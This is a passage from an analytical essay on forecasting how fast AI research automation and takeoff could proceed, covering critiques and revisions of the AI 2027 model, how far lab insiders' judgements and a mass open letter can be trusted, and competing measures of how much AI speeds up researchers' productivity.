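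They found this agreement surprising, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods multiply by the same 2.5, the estimated benefit of making every researcher as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that number from the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The rest of the third method came from five current or former employees of frontier companies, whose answers to a similar question ranged from 1.5 to 20. If people at the labs share a mistaken view of how much talent matters, the model contains the same mistake.

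### titotal's critique

The physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of *AI 2027* in June 2025. It covered the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, but not the takeoff supplement. Its objections about missing data apply more strongly to takeoff.

titotal's premise was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model unless it has strong conceptual support or fits existing data, and that this one had neither. Running the model backwards gave a poor fit to METR's past measurements and implausible values for how much AI had been speeding up research. The AI Futures Project traced most of this to a bug. Correcting the bug alone would have moved the median date nine months later. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, and a few of the authors' own, the simpler of the model's two versions moved from August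 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

After the bug fix, one of the model's two main growth curves fitted past data much better and the other fitted it worse. The modellers called the improvement luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

titotal also objected that the modellers had assumed accelerating growth instead of finding it in the data. They gave a 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less progress than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite at a date that depends only on the current doubling time and the 10%. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same date, which seems absurd.

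The authors answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. They also argued that AI which beats humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of progress, the horizon's growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Lifland has since raised his probability of such growth to about 90%.

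This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't show when. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial once tasks take weeks or months, and he admits the function he uses is too aggressive for shorter tasks. titotal's objection to this particular curve therefore still holds, even if the objection to any upward bend is much weaker. The authors also agreed with titotal that many curves fit the same data and lead to very different forecasts.

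The write-up of the more complex version of the model showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended using intuition to adjust a fitted curve, but conceded that they had combined the RE-Bench part badly with the rest. Adjusting a curve is reasonable, but titotal was right to criticise the write-up, because a reader who sees a fitted curve will assume that it produced the forecast.

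The authors' general reply was that forecasters have to estimate relevant factors even without data on them. METR's straight-line extrapolation, for instance, leaves out AI speeding up AI research, which amounts to assuming that the effect won't grow. Lifland added that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI timelines has implicitly bet that it is far off.

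That justifies putting an estimate in the model, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Each additional guess also gives the modellers another way to reach the answer they already expected.

### From model output to final forecast

The modellers forecast by adjusting their model's output for whatever they think the model leaves out. They call the result their all-things-considered view. The December 2025 post reports both the model's output and the all-things-considered view for Lifland.

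| Lifland's forecast, December 2025 | Model output | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved the date later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment before. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks better.

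For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could make a substantial difference within a year. It also leaves out the possibility that labs with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes are more likely to make takeoff slower than faster, but he gave these omissions more weight. His adjustment, based only on judgement, moved superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from less likely than not to more likely than not.

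Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he moved towards the model's longer timelines because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He kept the model's median and gave more probability to both very early and very late dates, partly because he had private information that pointed to shorter timelines. Readers of the forecast can't check that information. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and he says he eyeballed his takeoff distribution, shifting it towards the faster end.

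Readers can't calculate takeoff speed from these forecasts by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland told AXRP that his median was about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only 1.25 years. He gives some probability to very late dates and very long gaps, which makes the difference between his median dates larger than his median gap.

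### Five years later, then earlier again

The December 2025 model moved full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. With each input at its median, the earlier model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows:

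- About two years came from a smaller speed-up of research by AI before coding is fully automated.
- About one year came from new values for other inputs, mostly those that govern time horizons.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from including the compute that experiments need.

Most of these changes were corrections to how the model worked. The modellers wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

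Their takeoff estimates changed even more fundamentally. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 70% as long as the previous one, so progress accelerated. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, so progress would slow. Growing compute still pushes capabilities forward, and doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, not from any decline in AI's research ability between April and December.

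The forecasters' own dates moved less than their model's did. Lifland estimates that he moved his dates one to three years later overall. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, went from 2028 to 2030.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. In the podcast interview, Lifland said his timelines might already be somewhat shorter than in his last official update, and mentioned the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the revenue growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By the time METR reported on Anthropic in the autumn, his median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. Because that milestone can't come before an automated coder, his median for the automated coder must have moved at least two years earlier since December. This time he pointed to new information about AI, whereas the December revision had mostly corrected the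 model.

We should expect swings of this size from a model so sensitive to uncertain inputs. With Kokotajlo's values, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brings the date back to 2030. One unresolved choice can therefore move the date by as much as the December revision did. The model's intervals cover uncertainty about its inputs but can't cover undiscovered mistakes in its structure.

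New data may not help much in forecasting takeoff speed for some time. Kokotajlo expected little evidence on it during 2026 and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any input. One such dispute is whether an early takeoff would also be fast. In the model it tends to be, because if AI needs little progress to automate coding, it probably needs little to go further. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, since a later takeoff would start with far more compute already built. The answer determines whether the shorter timelines of 2026 are also a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

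### What a model is still good for

Writing a forecast as a model forces its author to be consistent. In the *AI 2027* model, AI that doubled the productivity of software research would have doubled the pace of software progress forever, however hard new improvements became to find. The authors didn't realise they were assuming this until they reworked the model. An insider who names a date from experience could be making the same mistake, and nobody, including the insider, would be able to find it.

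Publishing the model also let outsiders test its assumptions and code, which they can't do with Kokotajlo's private information. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a reader who found the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth suspicious and set its probability to about zero in the *AI 2027* code. titotal found the bug in the same code.

Models are most useful for showing which inputs matter most. In the December 2025 model, very fast takeoffs depend more on research taste than on faster coding. A forecaster can therefore learn more about takeoff by asking lab researchers how good AI has become at choosing experiments than by asking how much of their code it writes.

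## What lab researchers know, and why they tend to agree

When lab researchers say how good AI has become at choosing experiments, they usually mix private facts, firsthand experience and forecasts. The private facts include the scores of unreleased models and the amount of compute a company spends on experiments. The experience comes from working with AI every day and noticing where it helps and where it fails. Researchers infer their forecasts from both.

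### Facts, experience and forecasts

Private facts are the most useful to a modeller, because outsiders can't get them anywhere else and an auditor could check them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former researchers from leading AI companies, one of whom reported a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Knowing how long this backlog is at each lab would help settle whether extra AI researchers would speed up progress, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer from public figures.

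Outsiders learn many of these facts late. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI worked on the safety of GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, when only insiders and a few testers knew what it could do. The delay may grow. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release.

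An insider's forecast, by contrast, may depend little on private information. Clark of Anthropic, for example, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He bases this mainly on public information, including published benchmarks, METR's time horizons and Cotra's view that AI might handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He argues that AI mostly advances through unglamorous engineering, in which people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. AI has become very good at such work, so he thinks it could advance itself even without radical new ideas. He gives only a 30% chance for 2027 because he expects the job to require some creativity that AI hasn't yet shown. If AI still can't do the job by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency.

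Because this evidence is public, Clark's forecast deserves little extra weight for secret knowledge. His position may still have helped him, since years at a lab presumably taught him something about how much of the work is engineering, and private results may have influenced which public trends he found convincing. Readers can't tell how much each of these affected his forecast, and Clark may not be able to either.

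Some of the public evidence also comes from the labs. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast. The results are striking, but Anthropic chose to run this test and publish the scores.

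### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at them, and nine were academics. The other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies. The two earlier interview studies that Field and colleagues cite had eight and five participants.

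Most of the interviewees described a similar path, on which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of AI research. They disagreed about whether steady improvements would be enough for the rest of the path. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought so. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. The four former lab researchers had mixed views. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field reported that 12 of the 21 interviewees who had clearly addressed the question expected AI to match human AI researchers if current scaling trends continued.

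Not everyone held the view their employer would suggest. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a frontier company criticised the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Field and colleagues also found doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. The academics and the five people from elsewhere total only 14, so at least two of the doubters were current or former lab researchers.

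The split may look different in the wider field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. Researchers who found the idea silly or knew sensitive facts had good reason to decline an hour-long interview. Seven participants had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight came through related conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. The academics had therefore probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues. One PhD student told the interviewers that most AI researchers probably don't think about it at all.

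The classification is also uncertain. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. For the charts that compare labs with academia, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, assign each participant to a category. The groups have only seven and nine people, so moving two people to another category would noticeably change the comparison.

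The question was open to misunderstanding. Davidson and his co-authors use ASARA for AI that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading company. Field and colleagues chose a broader definition to avoid leading participants, telling them that it meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. An AI that wrote most of a lab's code might already meet that definition. When a lab researcher called the path clear and an academic saw obstacles, they may have been thinking of different kinds of AI.

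### What five researchers expected of full automation

In March 2024, the Forethought interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine a more precisely defined future, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough additional compute to run it. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how long the company would take to make progress that would ordinarily take a given number of years. The last column of the table shows the ordinary time divided by the time with AI.

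| Researcher | Estimate | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years' progress in 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
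| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

All five researchers expected far less than a 900-fold speed-up, and most named the time and compute that experiments take as the main reason. But in the core equation of the formal models, 900 times as much research effort makes progress 900 times as fast at first if λ is 1, and over 13,000 times as fast with the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. If the five researchers are even roughly right, a modeller who leaves the compute bottleneck out of the equation will greatly overestimate the effect of a sudden increase in labour.

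They disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger average speed-up over ten years' worth of progress than over three. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth to take under four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three years, so progress would slow sharply after the first few months. Working at a lab had not settled the question for these researchers, and modellers are divided on it too.

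Some of the estimates are inconsistent. If Researcher 5's company takes a year to make three years' worth of progress, it can't also make ten years' worth in a year, because the last seven years' worth would have to take no time. This mistake is easy to make in conversation, but a simulation would have prevented it.

The interviewers also asked how AI labour could make better use of scarce compute. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times as fast. Estimates of the benefit from never having bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Researcher 4 said better allocation of staff and chips didn't matter much, but Researcher 3 thought it could speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times. One interviewee warned that some methods work only at large scale. For instance, training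 on human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. These insiders were as divided as the modellers about whether small experiments can replace large ones.

The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. A broader sample might have given lower estimates. The interviews also took place before AI could write most of a lab's code, and researchers who have worked with later models may have changed their minds.

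### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when experts' intuitions are reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. But when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn those regularities.

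Developing expert judgement takes prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess offers both, and so does poker, since a player can learn the odds even though luck decides individual hands. Stock picking doesn't, because prices should already reflect any public information that might predict them, as Collins explains in *Expertise*.

When both conditions hold, experts can know more than they can explain. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say how they did it until researchers questioned them about particular cases. Some of the signs they used were missing from the medical literature.

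Without those conditions, experts can feel just as certain and be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. A lab researcher's confidence is therefore weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy.

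Lab researchers get some of the feedback they need to judge how much AI speeds up their work today. They give AI coding tasks many times a week and often find out within minutes or hours whether the code works, so they should be good at judging which tasks AI can handle. But they do each task only once, so they don't find out how long it would have taken without AI. A researcher's claim that "AI can now debug our training code" therefore deserves more trust than the same researcher's claim that "AI makes me four times as productive".

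Researchers get much slower feedback on their forecasts of when full automation will arrive. They can check last year's expectations against each new model, but a lab releases only a few major models a year. One participant in Field and colleagues' study said that people inside the labs remember the objections sceptics raised two and four years ago and have seen them turn out false. That is a good reason to distrust those particular objections, but it doesn't give researchers practice at predicting when the last human task will be automated.

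Some insiders say they haven't learned to predict the pace. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research, and some added comments. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with ten years in the field, wrote that the speed of progress has surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz called the recent pace a shock, even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Someone with a trained feel for the pace would sometimes forecast progress that was too fast and sometimes progress that was too slow. These two were repeatedly surprised by how fast it was, which suggests that their forecasts had been too slow. But people who have been surprised by fast progress are more likely to sign such a letter.

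Neither condition holds for the speed of progress after full automation, since nobody has had a chance to learn which cues predict it. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, and takeoff may not be. The estimates in the Forethought interviews range from 1.5 to 20 times, which is about the spread one would expect if intelligent people were guessing.

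Insiders do, however, know from experience how long experiments take, how often bugs ruin them, and how often a result from a small model holds for a large one. A modeller can ask about these and calculate the rest. The interviewers at Forethought partly did this by asking each researcher to choose a past project and estimate how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI labour. Asking what delayed that project, as the researchers in the neonatal unit asked about particular infants, would involve even less speculation.

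There is some evidence that a formal calculation can beat an expert's overall impression. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. One reason is that people often judge the same case differently on different days. So having more information, as insiders do, doesn't guarantee a better forecast. But Meehl's review is weaker support for takeoff models, because statisticians could fit those formulas to many past cases with known outcomes, and takeoff modellers have no such cases.

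### Why labs and universities disagree

If lab researchers expect a faster takeoff because they know more, outsiders should move towards their view. Field and colleagues' participants pointed to firsthand experience of progress, but also to who chooses to work at a lab, what companies gain from optimism, and what people can comfortably say at work. Any of the last three could produce the same gap between lab researchers and outsiders, even if the labs had no better information.

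Better information is a plausible but incomplete explanation for why lab researchers tend to agree. Lab staff see new models months before anyone else, and academics seem to take the subject more seriously as capable models reach them. In 2026, for example, a major machine learning conference held a workshop on recursive self-improvement. But if information were the whole explanation, people who leave a lab should keep the views they formed there, at least until their knowledge goes out of date. The four former lab researchers in the study were divided, although four people are too few to show much. Clark relied on public evidence, which also suggests that a person can reach the typical lab view without secret information.

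Self-selection would make lab researchers agree even if they learned nothing on the job. Several interviewees said that "deep believers" in AI often leave academia for the labs, which offer high salaries and large research budgets. A belief that someone held before joining doesn't come from inside knowledge, though it might still be correct. Researchers who joined early because they expected larger models to work have been right about a great deal. An interviewer could distinguish earlier beliefs from what insiders learned at the lab by asking what they expected before they joined and what has changed their minds since.

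AI companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors. A startup founder among the participants remarked that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and so must manage investors' expectations. But Field and colleagues anonymised their participants, who had nothing to gain from promoting their employers in an interview, and the lab researchers still mostly saw a clear path, so deliberate hype probably doesn't explain what they said. Money could still influence what they believe, because people whose savings depend on a company have a reason to find its plans convincing. That influence doesn't clearly favour belief in a very fast takeoff, because investors like growth but talk of an explosion that nobody can control also invites regulation.

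Workplace culture affects opinion in both labs and universities. Lab researchers said that their leaders raise recursive self-improvement themselves and encourage staff to discuss it. By contrast, a professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Decades of broken promises about AI gave academics good reason to be sceptical, but when they keep quiet to protect their reputations, their silence isn't evidence against a fast takeoff. Forecasters therefore can't treat academic opinion as a neutral baseline for measuring the labs' bias.

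These interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. A better test would be to ask lab researchers and academics to predict something that will be known within months, such as how a new kind of model will perform on a task that neither group has seen. If the lab researchers did much better, information would be the main explanation. If they agreed with one another but did no better than the academics, self-selection and culture would be more likely explanations.

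### Reasons to say less, and what a resignation shows

Insiders also face pressure to understate their views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

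Contracts can also keep insiders quiet. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an earlier open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. A lab that had found a way to speed up its research would also want to keep that from its rivals. A forecaster who marks down every insider's estimate as exaggerated could therefore make those estimates less accurate.

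Giving up money helps show that a researcher is sincere. An employee with valuable shares loses nothing by praising the company's prospects. *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. His warning is therefore much harder to dismiss as marketing.

A sincere forecast can still be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, this hasn't happened, and OpenAI still employs human researchers. The story is secondhand and concerns one person, but it shows that someone who has worked at a lab can be certain about timing and still be wrong.

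Resignations are also a biased sample of insider opinion. A researcher who becomes frightened may resign publicly and attract millions of readers, while one who comes to expect a slow takeoff has no reason to announce it and will probably keep working. And most of these warnings are about danger rather than speed. A person could expect AI to take ten years to get from automated research to superintelligence and still think it will probably end in disaster.

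### What a thousand signatures are worth

When many insiders agree, each one adds less evidence than an independent forecaster would, because colleagues read the same internal results, use the same models and discuss the future with each other. Averaging their forecasts would cancel most of their errors if those errors were independent, but it can't remove a mistake they all share.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, everybody makes the same error. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

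n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Variance measures how widely errors are spread. If each forecast has an error variance of V, the average of m independent forecasts has a variance of V/m. The average of n forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ has a variance of V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of forecasters | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
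|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between insiders' errors is 0.3, 1,000 insider opinions are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more insiders can't raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Going from ten insiders to 1,000 adds only about 0.6 of an independent opinion. A single outsider who is equally accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, adds a whole one if the forecaster weights the two sources properly. A plain average of all 1,001 answers would lose that benefit because it gives the outsider almost no weight.

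Nobody has measured ρ for lab researchers, so 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure it, somebody would have to compare many forecasts from the same people with what happened. Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, because people also agree when they are all correct. But self-selection and a common workplace culture both make a value near zero unlikely, and even with a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 opinions are only as informative as about ten independent ones.

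The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are the largest group of insiders to have made a public statement about automated AI research, and include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately pace that research. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. If each signature were a forecast and the errors had a correlation of 0.3, either total would carry as much information as 3.3 independent forecasts.

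The open letter's signatories agreed that it is "hard to predict exactly how much" automation will accelerate progress, and that there is "a real risk" of losing the ability to understand or control the results. Someone could honestly sign that whether they put the risk at 5% or 90%, so the signatures are not forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks or thinking that the time to intervene had come. He also concluded that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of how fast things will go. He may well be right, but the text they signed doesn't establish it.

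The 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy show how much the signatories differ. An engineer at Meta expects superhuman AI within three to ten years. An OpenAI employee cited other people's opinions, writing that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. An Anthropic employee doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet but worries that automated research could make it so. A scientist at Google signed despite believing that a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good.

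Signing also carried little professional risk for most of them. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it agreed AI development might need pacing, and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. These two companies employed about three quarters of the people on akrolsmir's list. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, so some may have expected repercussions. Later signers could also see which senior colleagues had already signed, which makes their signatures less independent.

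The letter is good evidence that concern about a rapid acceleration extends well beyond safety teams and a few people who resigned. It is a reason to reject forecasts that give such an acceleration almost no chance, but it can't help a forecaster choose between a takeoff of six months and one of five years.

Modellers share data and assumptions too, and there are far fewer of them. Many rely on METR's time horizons, the same few estimates of algorithmic progress and variations on one equation, and some of their papers share an author. If five modellers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their models would together be worth 1.7 independent ones. Some people also appear in both kinds of evidence. Clark published his own forecast, signed the letter and co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues, so treating these as three separate sources counts him three times.

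## Converting reported productivity gains into faster AI progress

Modellers most need insiders to report how much AI already speeds up research, because that sets the strength of the feedback loop at the start of a takeoff. This is usually called uplift, a term for any measure of how much more productive AI makes its users. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 from Claude Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed 1.55 for the same model at the same company. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point of AI capability would have been about 3% if they had used 1.55 instead of 4.

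### Four meanings of uplift

Part of the gap comes from the word itself. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes four notions:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster all staff would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times more staff the company would need, with the same mix of skills and knowledge but no AI, to be as productive as it is now.
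- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **The fraction of work done by AI** is a share, such as the percentage of lines of code that AI wrote.

A hypothetical office has ten people who write market reports. Without AI, each report takes one person a week, so the office finishes ten a week. With AI, it finishes 15, and AI drafts 90% of the text. AI also makes a set of charts for each report. A person would need another week to draw them by hand, but the clients ignore them. Without AI, the office would need 20 people to finish 15 reports a week, because a larger staff loses more time to coordination.

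| Notion | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | 1.5 | Ten people working 1.5 times as fast would finish 15 reports |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 2 | The office would need 20 people instead of ten |
| Current work acceleration | 3 | Ten people would need three weeks for 15 reports and 15 sets of charts |
| Fraction of work done by AI | 90% | AI drafts 90% of the text |

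The office delivers 1.5 times as many reports as before, although someone who hears "90%" might conclude that people now do a tenth of the work and that the office is ten times as productive.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example similar to the charts. It reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of software error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but the company describes them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Counting them as four years saved gives an enormous current work acceleration, while the serial measure includes only their value to the company.

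The current work measure can give high estimates of AI's speedup. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken on each task without AI. By this estimate, AI made the staff about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. The researcher believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower and treats the result as a soft upper bound. It covers only tasks that people chose to give to AI, which are probably the ones where AI helps most.

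Greenblatt prefers the serial measure for tracking how close a company is to full automation, but it also has problems. A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that sped-up staff without AI would still write less code than normal staff with AI, because writing code by hand would still be slow. They would spend the extra time on other things, so the comparison is between two different weeks of work. That's true, but a manager can still judge which week would be worth more to the company, which is the judgement the serial measure requires. The question is hard to answer in a quick poll, though, and few employees will have thought about it beforehand.

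### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the company asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. (The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so a few very high answers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 5.) Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

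The card also describes a separate survey of 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents said it was weak at managing itself through ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its work and choosing what to try. A tool can multiply people's output without replacing any of them, so these answers are compatible with the reported fourfold productivity gain. But they suggest that much of the research still had to wait for a person.

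Greenblatt complained that the public knew almost nothing about how Anthropic had run the productivity survey. Favaro and Clark later gave some details in *When AI builds itself*. In March 2026, 130 employees from across the company's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about 4 times as much. This is better than simply asking about productivity, because respondents were meant to leave out work like the unread charts. Favaro and Clark still expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

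A serial labour acceleration of 4 would mean that AI is as useful as having everyone do four hours of work in every hour, including when they are thinking or in meetings as well as when they are coding. Greenblatt thinks this very unlikely. He guesses 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believes Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

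He calls this a low-confidence guess. He said in the LessWrong discussion under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he also relied on talking to Anthropic employees and using the model himself. So the lower number is also a judgement, based partly on the same insiders. It has the advantage of a clear definition, but nobody has measured it.

Both numbers could be true of the same workplace. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast and doesn't change the other half. A job that took 40 hours now takes 20 + 5 = 25, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their week, and haven't yet noticed which tasks now slow them down. The commenter added that a company might gain even less than its average employee, because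 its work moves only as fast as the slowest necessary step. Greenblatt agreed but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap.

If he came to believe that the serial labour acceleration was 4, his median time until an automated coder would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his median for parity in AI research, when AI contributes more than humans do, would fall from five years to about 2.5. He says that almost all of this change would come from learning that AI is more capable than he thought, and so closer to the milestone, and very little from expecting faster progress. High uplift is therefore stronger evidence about when AI will reach these milestones than about how fast it will progress.

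### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if everyone agreed on the serial labour acceleration, AI progress would speed up by less, because research also needs compute for experiments. Greenblatt starts from the assumption that if staff worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute for experiments, software would improve X times as fast. He then divides the credit between the two:

software progress multiplier = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

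"Labour" here is the serial labour acceleration, and "compute" is the growth in compute for experiments. If compute stays the same, staff who work four times as fast improve software about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

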